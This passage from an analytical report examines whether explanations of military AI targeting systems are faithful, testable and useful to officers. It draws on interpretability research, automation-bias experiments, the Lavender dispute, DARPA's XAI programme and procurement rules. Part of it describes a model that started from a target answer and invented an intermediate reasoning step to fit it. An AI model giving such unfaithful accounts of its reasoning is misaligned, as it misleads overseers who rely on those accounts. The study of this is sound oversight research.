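There is no evidence that this happened at Minab, where Claude's part in the attack is uncertain, but it is the sort of mistake the experiments suggest one should expect. For systems in which a model takes many steps and calls other programs, *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) predicts that complying with legal duties to explain will depend more on reconstructing inputs, tool calls, approvals and outcomes than on presenting a chain of thought. Such a reconstruction would at least show that the model had received the label.

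### Tracing a model's internal mechanisms

Lindsey and colleagues used circuit tracing, which examines a model's internals rather than what it writes, to find out how the model added numbers. A single artificial neuron often has several unrelated functions, so they trained a replacement model that approximates the original with 30 million "features", many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. For a given prompt, software then graphs which features were active and how strongly each influenced the others. Error terms mark where the replacement differs from the original.

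The graph is a hypothesis, so the researchers test it on the original model. When given a sentence about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model answered "Austin". The graph suggested that it had first activated features for Texas. When the researchers suppressed those features and activated the ones for California instead, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This kind of test is much stronger evidence than the model's own description of its reasoning.

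Tracing a model's circuits can also show when it has reasoned backwards. In one case, the model started from a target answer and made up an intermediate step that would lead to it. If the same technique worked on a targeting model, it might reveal that the model had started from a database label and then assembled visual evidence to fit. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) develops this idea by tracing the circuits behind individual sentences of a chain of thought and comparing them with the text. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) suggests using such tools to find which features of an input led to an AI incident.

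For now, the method often produces nothing usable. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They warn that failing to find a problem would be very modest evidence that none exists. Unlike researchers, an inquiry cannot choose its case. It may also depend on the supplier, which controls the model's parameters and has an interest in the outcome.

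A deeper problem is that several different explanations may fit the same model. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined networks small enough for researchers to list every candidate explanation, and found many incompatible ones that all passed the field's strict causal tests. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) examined full language models, and in one study disabled the same neurons in two standard ways, by setting them to zero and by giving them values from other inputs. The two methods gave opposite results on whether the neurons mattered.

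*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that an analyst has to make when studying a circuit, and traced their effects on a legal filing for a regulator. It found that the evidence did not hold up when analysts made different but equally defensible choices. If the same applies to a targeting model, two honest experts could give an inquiry opposite accounts of the same nomination without either making a mistake.

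In November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still judged that mechanistic analysis supports stronger claims than any other interpretability method, but takes a lot of resources and is often incomplete. Mechanistic analysis seems best suited to finding leads that investigators can check by other means.

### What an inquiry could use as evidence

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court told federal judges assessing an expert's method to consider whether others can test it, whether other experts have reviewed it, how often it errs, whether standards control its use and whether the field generally accepts it. A military inquiry need not apply these rules, but they are a sensible guide to what it should believe.

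Heat maps and feature scores do poorly at showing how a model reached its decision, mainly because nobody can state their error rate on real cases in which the true explanation is unknown. A language model's stated reasons do worse, because their measured faithfulness varies with the task and the evaluator. In response to such failures, Rudin recommends using interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones.

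Some military research on measuring explanations has focused on users' reactions rather than on whether the explanations are true to the model. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018), sponsored by the US Air Force's research laboratory, presents a questionnaire on how satisfying people find an explanation. It includes statements such as "This explanation of how the [software, algorithm, tool] works seems complete". The questionnaire measures whether users feel that they understand a system. An explanation that describes schoolbook addition might well score highly even though the model computed the sum in a different way.

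Some lawyers worry that an explanation can satisfy people without being true. Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, argue that the law requires reasons largely because having to give them makes a human decision-maker more careful. A separate method that explains an output afterwards has no such effect on the model. The paper finds that machine explanations serve only one of the law's purposes well, making a decision-maker's authority easier to accept. In an inquiry, such an explanation could make a bad nomination look better founded than it was.

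Controlled re-runs come closest to the standard in *Daubert*, provided that the question is narrow enough. Suppose an investigator wants to know whether the false database label caused a language model to nominate a school. She loads the archived version with its original settings and runs the stored case 200 times, because the model's output varies. It nominates the school 180 times. She then changes only the label, to "unverified", and runs the case another 200 times. The model nominates the school 30 times, so the original label raised the rate from 15% to 90%. Another expert can repeat the test, try different wording and calculate the margin of error without having to interpret the model's neurons.

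The result would show that correcting the label would probably have kept the school off the list, and the military would know which other entries to check. It would not explain the other 30 nominations or prove what happened on the one run that reached the officer.

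## Whether explanations help people catch wrong targets

Researchers have tested in many experiments, mostly with civilians and harmless tasks, whether explanations help people spot an AI's mistakes. The explanations only sometimes helped, and they often made people agree with the AI more. Most demands for explanation are based on the assumption that an operator who sees why a system nominated a target will be better at rejecting the wrong ones. Even a faithful explanation may not have this effect, because the operator has to read it, understand it and find something in it that she can check.

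### How trust can rise while accuracy falls

An explanation can increase an operator's trust, which here means that she accepts more of the system's nominations. It can also make her trust better placed by helping her tell correct nominations from wrong ones. Joint accuracy is the share of final decisions that are correct when she and the system work together.

Suppose a system makes 100 nominations, of which 80 are correct, and an operator accepts or rejects each one. These invented counts compare her decisions with no explanation, with a fluent one she can't check, and with one that points to something she can look up:

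| | No explanation | Fluent explanation | Checkable explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct nominations accepted, out of 80 | 68 | 72 | 72 |
| Wrong nominations accepted, out of 20 | 8 | 16 | 5 |
| All nominations accepted | 76 | 88 | 77 |
| Right decisions, out of 100 | 80 | 76 | 87 |

With the fluent explanation, she trusts the system more, accepting 88 nominations instead of 76, but her accuracy falls. She accepts 90% of the correct nominations and 80% of the wrong ones, so she hardly distinguishes between them. With the checkable explanation, she trusts the system about as much as she did with no explanation, but she is much better at telling correct nominations from wrong ones.

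Joint accuracy can also mislead, because it counts a missed command post and an attack on a clinic as equal errors. An operator who approved every nomination would make 80 right decisions, as many as the operator with no explanation, but would catch none of the 20 wrong nominations. The second row of the table matters most for civilians.

Some experiments ask people to decide both before and after they see the AI's answer, which allows more precise measures. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of software that detects cyberattacks on drones, uses two such measures. The first reflects how often people who were wrong switch to the AI's correct answer. The second reflects how often people who were right keep their answer when the AI is wrong, which is closer to what an overseer of targeting needs to know.

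### Evidence from civilian tasks

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in early studies where explanations seemed to help, the AI was usually much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people agree with it raised their scores. In one study, people judging whether reviews were fake were 51% accurate on their own and 75% accurate with the AI, but the AI alone was 87% accurate.

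For their own experiments, Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 people and chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. Participants either judged whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was positive or answered 20 questions from law-school admission tests. Some saw only the AI's answer and confidence, while others also saw an explanation, such as highlighting on the words that most influenced the answer.

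On the beer reviews, people working alone got 82% right and the AI got 84%. People working with the AI got 89% when they saw its confidence score, and 88% when they also saw the highlighted words. That difference was not statistically significant, and the other two tasks showed no significant difference either. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's answer helped people when the AI was right but made them do worse when it was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations helped even when the AI was wrong, possibly because most people could easily spot its mistakes there.

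On the beer reviews, 70% of participants who saw explanations written by a person found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the confidence score, but the first group was not significantly more accurate. An explanation could therefore score higher on a satisfaction questionnaire, like the one the US Air Force's laboratory sponsored, without helping people catch more errors.

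One design did seem to make people more careful. When the AI was unsure, the software also highlighted evidence for the second most likely answer, and participants agreed with the AI less often. A targeting system could similarly show an officer the signs that a building might be a clinic. In the experiment, though, participants' accuracy did not improve significantly.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). Neither explanations nor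 confidence scores made a significant difference.

Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered more. When people outperformed the AI, the two together did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46). For example, people in one experiment identified birds with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the software. Analysts who recognised tanks better than early versions of Maven were in this favourable position. If newer models match or exceed human performance, as the agency that runs the programme says, people may find the remaining mistakes harder to catch, with or without explanations.

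Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same researchers published an update in *AutoAnalysis* that covers only generative AI, such as chatbots (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). They pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers and found much the same pattern. People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). This time, though, people gained more from AI when it provided an explanation (p = 0.002).

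This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that explanations help people catch errors. The researchers call the analysis exploratory, because experiments with explanations may differ from the rest in other ways. The comparison is also with people working alone, so if the AI is usually right, an explanation that only persuades people to agree with it will raise their scores. Bansal and colleagues found this problem in the early studies.

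People can also trust software too much and too little in the same task. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* describes five earlier experiments in which participants compared photographs of faces using simulated recognition software. When the software was more than 90.5% accurate, they did better than without it but never as well as the software alone. They overturned some of its correct decisions and failed to correct some of its mistakes.

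### When an explanation makes checking easy

Explanations have worked better when they made an answer quick to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and Jörke (2022) had people look for the exit of a maze with a simulated AI. Checking whether a path drawn through a maze hits a wall takes far less effort than solving the maze. Vasconcelos and Jörke argue that people weigh the effort of engaging with an explanation against the benefit of getting the answer right, and they found conditions in which explanations made people less likely to accept wrong answers.

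Fok (2023) generalizes this in *In Search of Verifiability*, arguing that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. Fok also argues that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation. This theory fits Bansal's results, since highlighted words in a beer review don't prove that the reviewer liked the beer.

It also suggests which explanations would help with the two-storey building. If the explanation cites the rooftop antenna, the officer can confirm in the photograph that the antenna is there, but this verifies only the explanation and not the nomination, because a clinic may have an antenna too. If it cites a database entry listing the building as a barracks, she can compare the entry with a current map. A sign outside a clinic would show that the nomination was wrong, as a wall would in the maze.

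An uninformative explanation can be worse than none. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments in which some participants saw heat maps that carried no information about how an image classifier worked. They were worse at predicting its decisions than people who saw no explanation. The heat maps that do not change when researchers randomise a model could mislead an officer in the same way. Developers seldom look for such effects, as the title of *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) indicates.

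### Experiments with military tasks

The most alarming military results come from experiments in which participants received no explanations. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial images for 650 milliseconds each, with symbols marking enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to say whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

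When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer 58% of the time in the laboratory and 67% of the time online. Their accuracy fell from 72% to 54% in the laboratory, and from 65% to 41% online. Accuracy could fall below 50% because the robot contradicted people whether or not they were right. Online participants were initially right 65% of the time, so its advice to change was wrong about as often.

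The researchers had reminded participants that mistakes could kill children, and the robot had told them that it was fallible. People were more reluctant to change an answer from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian, which suggests that they took the task seriously. But the task tested memory under great uncertainty, whereas a real officer can look at the image again. Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble military procedure.

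*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft as friendly or hostile from features such as the shape of the tail. They had seven or ten seconds, then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with somewhat more, then fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI. The advice was randomly right or wrong, so switching was sometimes correct.

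That survey dates from 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. In May 2025, researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had also attended university. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the civilians 18%, after adjustment for differences such as skill at the task. This is the best evidence so far that military training may protect against automation bias. But the study can't show that training was the cause, and cadets are not experienced targeting officers.

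The cadets switched nearly twice as often when they read that their adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" as when they read that testing was still under way. Kahn and colleagues had assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the supposedly well-tested adviser was no more accurate than the other, yet they treat the difference as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Reassurance about testing can also mislead people, so Wood's warning that explanations may create misplaced trust applies to test results too.

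Kahn and colleagues also looked at algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject good advice because it comes from a machine, and found no difference between cadets and civilians. They cite the USS Vincennes disaster as an example of algorithm aversion, saying the crew rejected correct information from the ship's system. Crootof cites the same disaster as an example of automation bias. A policy that only teaches officers to doubt their software could therefore cause mistakes as well as prevent them.

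*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) provides the strongest evidence in favour of explanations in a military setting. In the experiment, 131 Australian students chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on each of 200 missions. Software recommended one and was right 75% of the time. For half the missions, the screen also showed how the software had reached its recommendation, including how conditions such as the environment would affect both vehicles. With this information, participants used the advice more accurately, decided faster and found the work less demanding.

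A label that showed whether the software was "somewhat" or "highly" confident had no overall benefit. When the software was less confident, participants rejected more wrong recommendations but also more correct ones. The explanation probably did better because the screen showed everything participants needed to find the right answer, and the explanation did part of the calculation. A photograph of a building, by contrast, does not show an officer everything they need to know about who is inside.

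Earlier experiments were less encouraging about whether transparency helps people reject bad advice, which is the question that matters most for civilians. Tatasciore and colleagues note that in two of them, more transparency improved accuracy mainly by leading people to accept more good advice rather than reject more bad advice. In another experiment, by different researchers, more transparency made people worse at telling good advice from bad.

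*Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* describes what appears to be the closest experiment to explained target recognition. A simulated system classified data from up to nine satellites as showing ground troops or not, and was right either 67% or 84% of the time. Participants could ask to review a classification and see three pieces of satellite data and the system's confidence. The design is realistic because an officer may open some files and not others. But the study was meant to model trust, and a model of trust doesn't show how many wrong targets the evidence would help officers catch.

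People may defer less to a computer when a question is openly moral. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical military decisions, one participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Nobody who had a robot adviser described following it blindly. But these are self-reports, and someone who distrusts a computer's morals may still trust it to identify a building as a command post.

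No published experiment appears to have tested whether explanations help serving targeting officers reject wrong nominations. A Senate bill from Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton, the Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness Act, could help produce evidence on this question. According to Just Security, the bill would require the Pentagon to study when AI improves its personnel's performance and when AI worsens it.

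### How many minutes there are for each target

An explanation can help only if someone has time to use it. The Pentagon's AI chief declared that Maven workflows had contributed to strikes on 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours. If reviewers divide the targets equally among themselves,

minutes per target = desks × hours × 60 ÷ targets

One desk that never closed would have had 96 × 60 ÷ 2,000 ≈ 2.9 minutes for each. More desks change this considerably:

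| Review desks open day and night | Minutes per target | People needed for three shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 3 |
| 7 | 20 | 21 |
| 20 | 58 | 60 |
| 50 | 144 | 150 |

A team of about 20 could staff seven desks and spend 20 minutes on each target, which is enough time to read an explanation and compare it with a map. But if the same commander must also approve every target, he has only 2.9 minutes for each, however many analysts work for him. He can gain time only by delegating approvals or slowing the campaign.

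The average time per target was somewhat higher over a longer period. Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, which would leave a single desk about 4.2 minutes for each. Airwars counted 17,000 American and Israeli targets in 40 days and called the pace "near unprecedented in modern conflict", though Just Security cautions that nobody can definitively attribute it to AI.

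None of these averages measures how long anyone looked at a target. Preparing targets before a war does not guarantee careful checking, since people had years to correct the entry for the school at Minab and did not.

Most of the experiments involved much quicker decisions. Bansal's participants spent about 17 seconds on each review, and participants who identified aircraft had at most ten. They had no other sources to consult, whereas an officer with 20 minutes can request a new photograph or call another agency. The experiments may therefore underestimate how much a good explanation could help her, but they are a better guide to what happens when she has only seconds.

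### The dispute over Lavender

The best-known claim of such hurried reviews comes from *+972 Magazine*, which reported in April 2024 that Israeli officers spent about 20 seconds on each name that the Lavender system flagged. The magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call, published the accounts of six intelligence officers. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people, and one recalled handling dozens of targets a day.

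The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people soldiers could attack. It added that its rules required analysts to examine each target independently and verify that the target met the definitions in international law and the military's own additional restrictions.

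Later writers still disagree about whether Lavender is a case of overreliance. Just Security uses it as an example, citing reports that operators often treated its output as a human decision. Kahn and colleagues, citing a December 2024 *Washington Post* investigation, call the claim that operators had only seconds "likely incorrect". They attribute the military's use of Lavender to the levels of confidence its commanders were willing to accept.

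These accounts could both be partly true. The rule is what the military told its analysts to do, while the officers described what they had done, perhaps in only some units or weeks. Logs of how long each file was open and what else the analyst consulted could settle much of the dispute, but the military does not appear to have published any.

If the officer's account is accurate, a lack of time does not fully explain the short checks. Checking sixty targets for 20 seconds each takes only 20 minutes. Checking each for five minutes would have taken five hours, which one person could manage in a shift without other duties. Commanders who accept quick checks can therefore limit the value of an explanation as much as the pace of a war does.

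### When an explanation is worth an operator's time

The time an operator spends on explanations should be compared with the number of errors it helps her catch:

minutes per extra error caught = minutes per explanation ÷ (share of nominations that are wrong × extra share of those she catches)

Suppose a reviewer needs three minutes to read an explanation and check what it cites, and this helps her catch an extra 20% of wrong nominations. If 5% of nominations are wrong, each extra error caught takes 3 ÷ (0.05 × 0.2) = 300 minutes, or five hours. If she uses explanations only for nominations with a calibrated score of 0.79, of which 21% are wrong, each extra error caught takes about 71 minutes. Five hours may still be reasonable to prevent an attack on a clinic, but the low-scoring group is the better place to start.

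She also has to consider what else she could do with the three minutes. If looking at a current map would catch half the wrong nominations, it would take only two hours to catch each error at the 5% rate, and the map should come first. The October 2026 update found that people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task, which is another reason for the operator to consult sources the model didn't use instead of repeating its analysis.

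Explanations are most useful when they identify a source that the person reviewing the target can check. "The database has listed this building as a barracks since 2011" and "the radio call came from within 200 metres" both give the reviewer something to look up. A paragraph about how the building's features are consistent with military use mainly gives the reviewer reasons to agree.

She also needs the authority to act on what she finds. If rejecting a nomination requires a written defence and approving one requires only a click, the effort of disagreeing may outweigh the benefit of a good explanation. Asking her to decide before she sees the system's answer might encourage her to think for herself, but it isn't enough. Participants in the robot and aircraft experiments had to do this, and many still changed correct answers to wrong ones.

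Before a military puts explanations on operators' screens, it should test officers on a mix of correct and wrong target nominations, with and without explanations, under realistic time limits. It should measure how many wrong nominations they accept, not just how much they like the software. If the explanations don't reduce that number, the officers' time would be better spent examining another photograph.

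## Whether demands for explanation change what is built

There is little public evidence that demands for explanation have changed the models in military AI. The clearest changes so far are in how the military checks its data. A military that tested explanations on its officers and found them unhelpful would still have to get something better from its supplier, whose engineers work to a contract that may not mention the policy an overseer relies on.

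### How a demand reaches an engineer

Directive 3000.09 requires the technology in autonomous weapons to be explainable by relevant personnel. Before this rule can affect a system, a programme office has to write a requirement into the contract, testers have to check the system against it, and an official has to be willing to keep the system out of service if it fails.

Suppose the contract for the system that nominates the two-storey building says only that its outputs "shall be explainable". The supplier adds a heat map that colours the rooftop antenna. A tester may suspect that the map has little to do with the score, but the contract sets no pass mark, and the supplier can reply that it has delivered an explanation. If the government then requests more, the supplier can treat this as a contract change and ask for more money. For commercial products, the standard federal terms allow changes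 only if both sides agree.

A contract could instead contain requirements that a product can fail:

- When testers remove the factor that the explanation names, the score falls below the nomination threshold in at least 90 of 100 cases.
- Officers working under realistic time limits accept at least a quarter fewer wrong nominations with the explanations than without them, and reject no more correct ones.
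- The screen shows the origin and date of every source behind a nomination.
- The supplier keeps each version of the model for ten years and can re-run a stored case within a week.

These numbers are invented, and officials could dispute all of them. The removal test would need a rule for models like Model C, in which either of two signals is enough. But a heat map that does not depend on the model would fail the test, giving the supplier a financial reason to build something else.

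Someone must also be prepared to reject a system whose outputs nobody can explain. The officials who approve autonomous weapons have that power, but no public record appears to show the Pentagon keeping a system out of service for this reason.

### Four design responses

A supplier can respond to a demand for explanation in four ways:

| Response | What changes for the two-storey building | Evidence that would show it |
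|---|---|---|
| No change | Nothing, and the officer still sees only 0.87 | The same model, screen and stored data before and after the demand, perhaps with new paperwork |
| Explanation display | A panel names the antenna | The same scores on the same cases, with a new panel beside them |
| Better logging and data provenance | The file shows where each source came from and how old it is | An investigator can trace a stored case back to its sources and run it again |
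| Readable model | A points table or something similar replaces the neural network | A calculation that people can read, and a record of why the military chose it |

Adding a display is usually easy because engineers can leave the model alone. Tracking data provenance (who produced a piece of data and what later happened to it) is harder because dates and labels have to survive as data passes between databases that different agencies own. Using a readable model can reduce accuracy by almost nothing or by a great deal, depending on the data.

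Even when a design changes, a demand for explanation may not be the cause. Palantir, for example, advertises tools in its commercial Foundry platform that trace how data has moved and log what users have done. Banks and hospitals want such tools too, so the tools' existence doesn't show that Palantir built them because military overseers asked for them.

### DARPA's explainable AI programme

The Pentagon's largest known attempt to change the models themselves was a DARPA research programme that ran from 2017 to 2021. Gunning and Aha write in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that it aimed to create systems whose decisions "can be understood and appropriately trusted by end users". Eleven teams worked on explainable systems, another studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory ran the evaluation. The teams could build interpretable models, modify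 neural networks so that they produced explanations, or train a simpler model to approximate an opaque one.

Turek, who managed the programme in its later years, reports in his slides *Explainable AI (XAI)* that about 12,700 people took part in the user studies. Researchers guided some 1,900 of them through the experiments, and the rest worked unsupervised, many online. People preferred systems that gave explanations. But the explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough that they needed help, and the effort of interpreting an explanation could make them do worse. Turek also reports that explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, while Bansal and colleagues found the opposite on two of their three tasks. The large number of participants doesn't settle the matter, because the slides give no effect sizes and the studies covered many different tasks.

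DARPA originally planned for the teams to test their methods on common problems, but decided it would learn more from a variety of problems. The Naval Research Laboratory developed a system for scoring the quality of the teams' user studies. Using varied problems was reasonable for research, but the programme ended without a common measure of explanations that a contract could cite. Its managers concluded that there was no universal solution, because different users need different explanations.

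Trying to explain a system can change its design. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes an AI agent that had learned to play Amidar, an Atari game in which the player covers a board while avoiding enemies. The agent played well and appeared to dodge enemies at the last moment, but the researchers' software could not produce sensible explanations of its moves. They eventually suspected that the problem was in the agent, not the software. When they removed the enemies or marked parts of the board as already visited, the agent's score collapsed. It had memorised good moves for familiar situations and had no general rule to explain.

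The team then compared ways of training agents in another game. After training on 10,000 variants of the environment, agents using the type of algorithm behind the Amidar agent handled 80% of new variants, and agents using an alternative handled 90%. A targeting model that had memorised its training pictures would be dangerous in the same way, and a failed explanation might be the first warning. But these researchers wanted to know why their explanations made no sense, whereas a supplier with a delivery date could have chosen a method that always produces a plausible picture.

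The same team later had people play a small battle in the game StarCraft II. Participants could command both groups of soldiers themselves or hand one over to an AI that was good in some situations and bad in others. After seeing explanations, they better understood when the AI would do well, and their scores improved. The researchers found no significant improvement without explanations. An earlier version had been less successful because non-experts couldn't learn enough about a complicated AI in about an hour.

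Participants studied the explanations in reviews after a game because the agents were too complex to explain during play. This suggests explanations could help with the kind of training Wood recommends for handlers. It is weaker evidence that an explanation panel would help an officer who reads it before approving a strike.

A few of the programme's methods changed the model's answers as well as explaining them. Turek's slides present Guided Zoom, which checks whether the part of an image that led to a classification resembles the evidence the model relied on in training. It raised accuracy from 87.5% to 88.9% on pictures of aircraft and from 82.3% to 85.0% on birds. The gains are small, but they count against the idea that explainability always reduces accuracy.

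DARPA also paid for a public toolkit that collects the programme's software. *XAITK*, the paper that introduced it, says one aim of the toolkit was to help useful methods move to "interested partners". Kitware, which develops the toolkit, reports in *CDAO JATIC* (2024) that it became part of the Pentagon's shared software for testing AI models. Kitware received $2.2 million for another year of work on this toolkit and a second one, which tests how models perform on degraded images.

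DARPA's work therefore reached the Pentagon, but mainly as a way for testers to examine computer-vision models. The toolkit produces heat maps, which have weaknesses but may still give testers useful leads. In late 2024, Kitware still described moving the tools into "more operational environments" as a goal. There appears to be no public evidence that a targeting system in service uses the tools to explain target nominations to its operators.

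### What the Pentagon asks suppliers for

The responsible-AI toolkit from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) is the closest the Pentagon comes to connecting its ethics principles with its engineers' work. The checklist in CDAO's *SHIELD Assessment* includes some very good questions. Project teams have to consider "How will user understanding be measured?", what ensures data provenance, and whether the data have become stale. An honest answer to the last question might have drawn attention to the old entries in the Iran database.

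The checklist also prompts teams to check that every requirement has benchmarks of success and failure, but lets them choose the benchmarks. A team could measure user understanding with a satisfaction questionnaire and set a low pass mark. CDAO's *RAI Toolkit Executive Summary* lists standardised contract language among the additions planned for "in the near future", so this version did not supply the contract wording a programme office would need.

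Pentagon slides in CSIAC's *The DoD's Approach to Responsible AI and the RAI Toolkit* (2024) list explainability tools among the software that helps developers and testers. The slides list documents that describe a dataset or a model, such as data cards and model cards, as the way to trace data sources and limitations. If explainability tools are used this way, an operator may benefit from an explanation only indirectly, when an engineer uses it to find a fault.

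Other demands have reached contracts much faster. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026 setting out a new AI strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a named official to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days (Department of War, 2026). He also gave the CDAO 90 days to set benchmarks for "model objectivity" as a primary criterion for buying AI, according to text quoted in R Street's *Tech leader*. The same article quotes a critic who calls that deadline unrealistic for such a difficult problem.

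"Objectivity" is at least as hard to define as "explainable", but Hegseth assigned an office to define it, set a deadline and made the result a factor in the Pentagon's choice of suppliers. He could have done the same for explanations. The strategy doesn't mention ethical AI use, as Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) points out, although it doesn't explicitly withdraw the older policies.

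The strategy may also make those policies easier to avoid. It creates a Barrier Removal Board that can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows AI delivery, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*. On its face, that power could cover Directive 3000.09's explainability clause and the toolkit, since neither is a statute. No waiver of either has become public. The strategy also directs officials to measure "cycle time and adoption rates", so a programme manager who delays a system to improve its explanations will score worse on those measures.

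Congress has considered both rapid deployment and oversight of military AI. The House Armed Services Committee's draft of *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* put a framework for rapidly deploying AI models directly before a section on autonomous and AI-enabled systems. The committee's summary of that section calls for rules on testing, auditability and "rapid revalidation", but does not mention explainability. Suppliers would probably respond to such rules with better logs and faster tests. Just Security notes that most of the Senate's bills also require testing without specifying what a system must achieve.

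*Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, recommends that the Pentagon standardise safety thresholds in procurement and stop relying on vendor-led pilots. The proposal is mainly about safety and performance, but procurement standards could also include thresholds for explanations.

The European Union's 2021 regulation on the European Defence Fund, which pays for joint military research and development, denies funding to lethal autonomous weapons that don't allow meaningful human control over decisions to strike people. A project can therefore be refused funding before engineering work begins. But the condition concerns control rather than explanation, and by itself it would not stop a company from developing opaque software that recommends targets to a person. The EU's AI Act, which imposes transparency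 duties on many civilian systems, does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes.

### Reasons for refusing a loan

Consumer credit in the United States provides the best-documented comparison, because lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules entitle a refused applicant to the specific, principal reasons, so the lender can't just say that she failed to reach the qualifying score.

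The official commentary on the rules also describes ways to identify the reasons. A lender that uses a points table can compare the applicant with people who scored at or just above the pass mark, and report the factors on which she fell furthest behind. With invented numbers:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average near the pass mark | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 35 | 60 | 25 |
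| Share of credit limit in use | 20 | 38 | 18 |
| Length of credit history | 22 | 25 | 3 |
| Recent applications for credit | 18 | 17 | −1 |
| Total | 95 | 140 | 45 |

The lender would tell her by letter that the main reasons were her payment history and her heavy use of existing credit. An examiner can repeat the subtraction to check the letter's accuracy. No American military policy defines an explanation this precisely.

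In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that enforces much of this law, told lenders they could not use an algorithm that was too complicated for them to give specific and accurate reasons. The Senate's S. 4656, by contrast, would require people to understand a military system's outputs only "to the extent technically feasible".

The credit rules seem to have influenced model choice, but not uniformly. Many lenders still use points tables or the simple statistical models behind them. Equifax, a credit bureau, developed a neural network with a constraint that keeps each factor working in one direction, so that an extra missed payment can never raise a score. This allows lenders to give consistent reasons. Other lenders use less restricted models and calculate the reasons afterwards with Shapley values or similar methods. This adds an explanation display to an opaque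 model, with the weaknesses of those methods.

It is also hard to know how much of this the law caused. Lenders were using points tables before Congress required them to give reasons, so the law did not create readable models, though it probably made lenders slower to abandon them. Rules against discrimination and bank supervisors' demands for model validation also encouraged lenders to keep them, and nobody can observe how the American credit market would have developed without these laws.

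Military targeting lacks most of the conditions that make the credit rules work. A refused borrower is told of the decision by letter and can sue. A court can award her punitive damages of up to $10,000 on top of her losses, and lenders make millions of such decisions, so a faulty method of giving reasons could be expensive. People on a target list have made no application that would alert them to a decision, and they normally get no notice of one.

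Militaries would keep most explanations secret from the people affected anyway, and an enemy who learned the reasons for a system's decisions could use them to deceive it. Lending also differs from targeting because lenders work mostly with tables of data and eventually find out who repaid, while a targeting system may have to interpret photographs and its users get much less feedback.

The comparison still partly holds despite these differences. A weapons reviewer or commander has a security clearance, can receive an explanation in secret and can refuse approval without going to court. The Pentagon could give these people an equivalent of the credit commentary that sets a fixed method for finding the main reasons and bars any system from entering service without those reasons.

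### Chat models and the dispute with Anthropic

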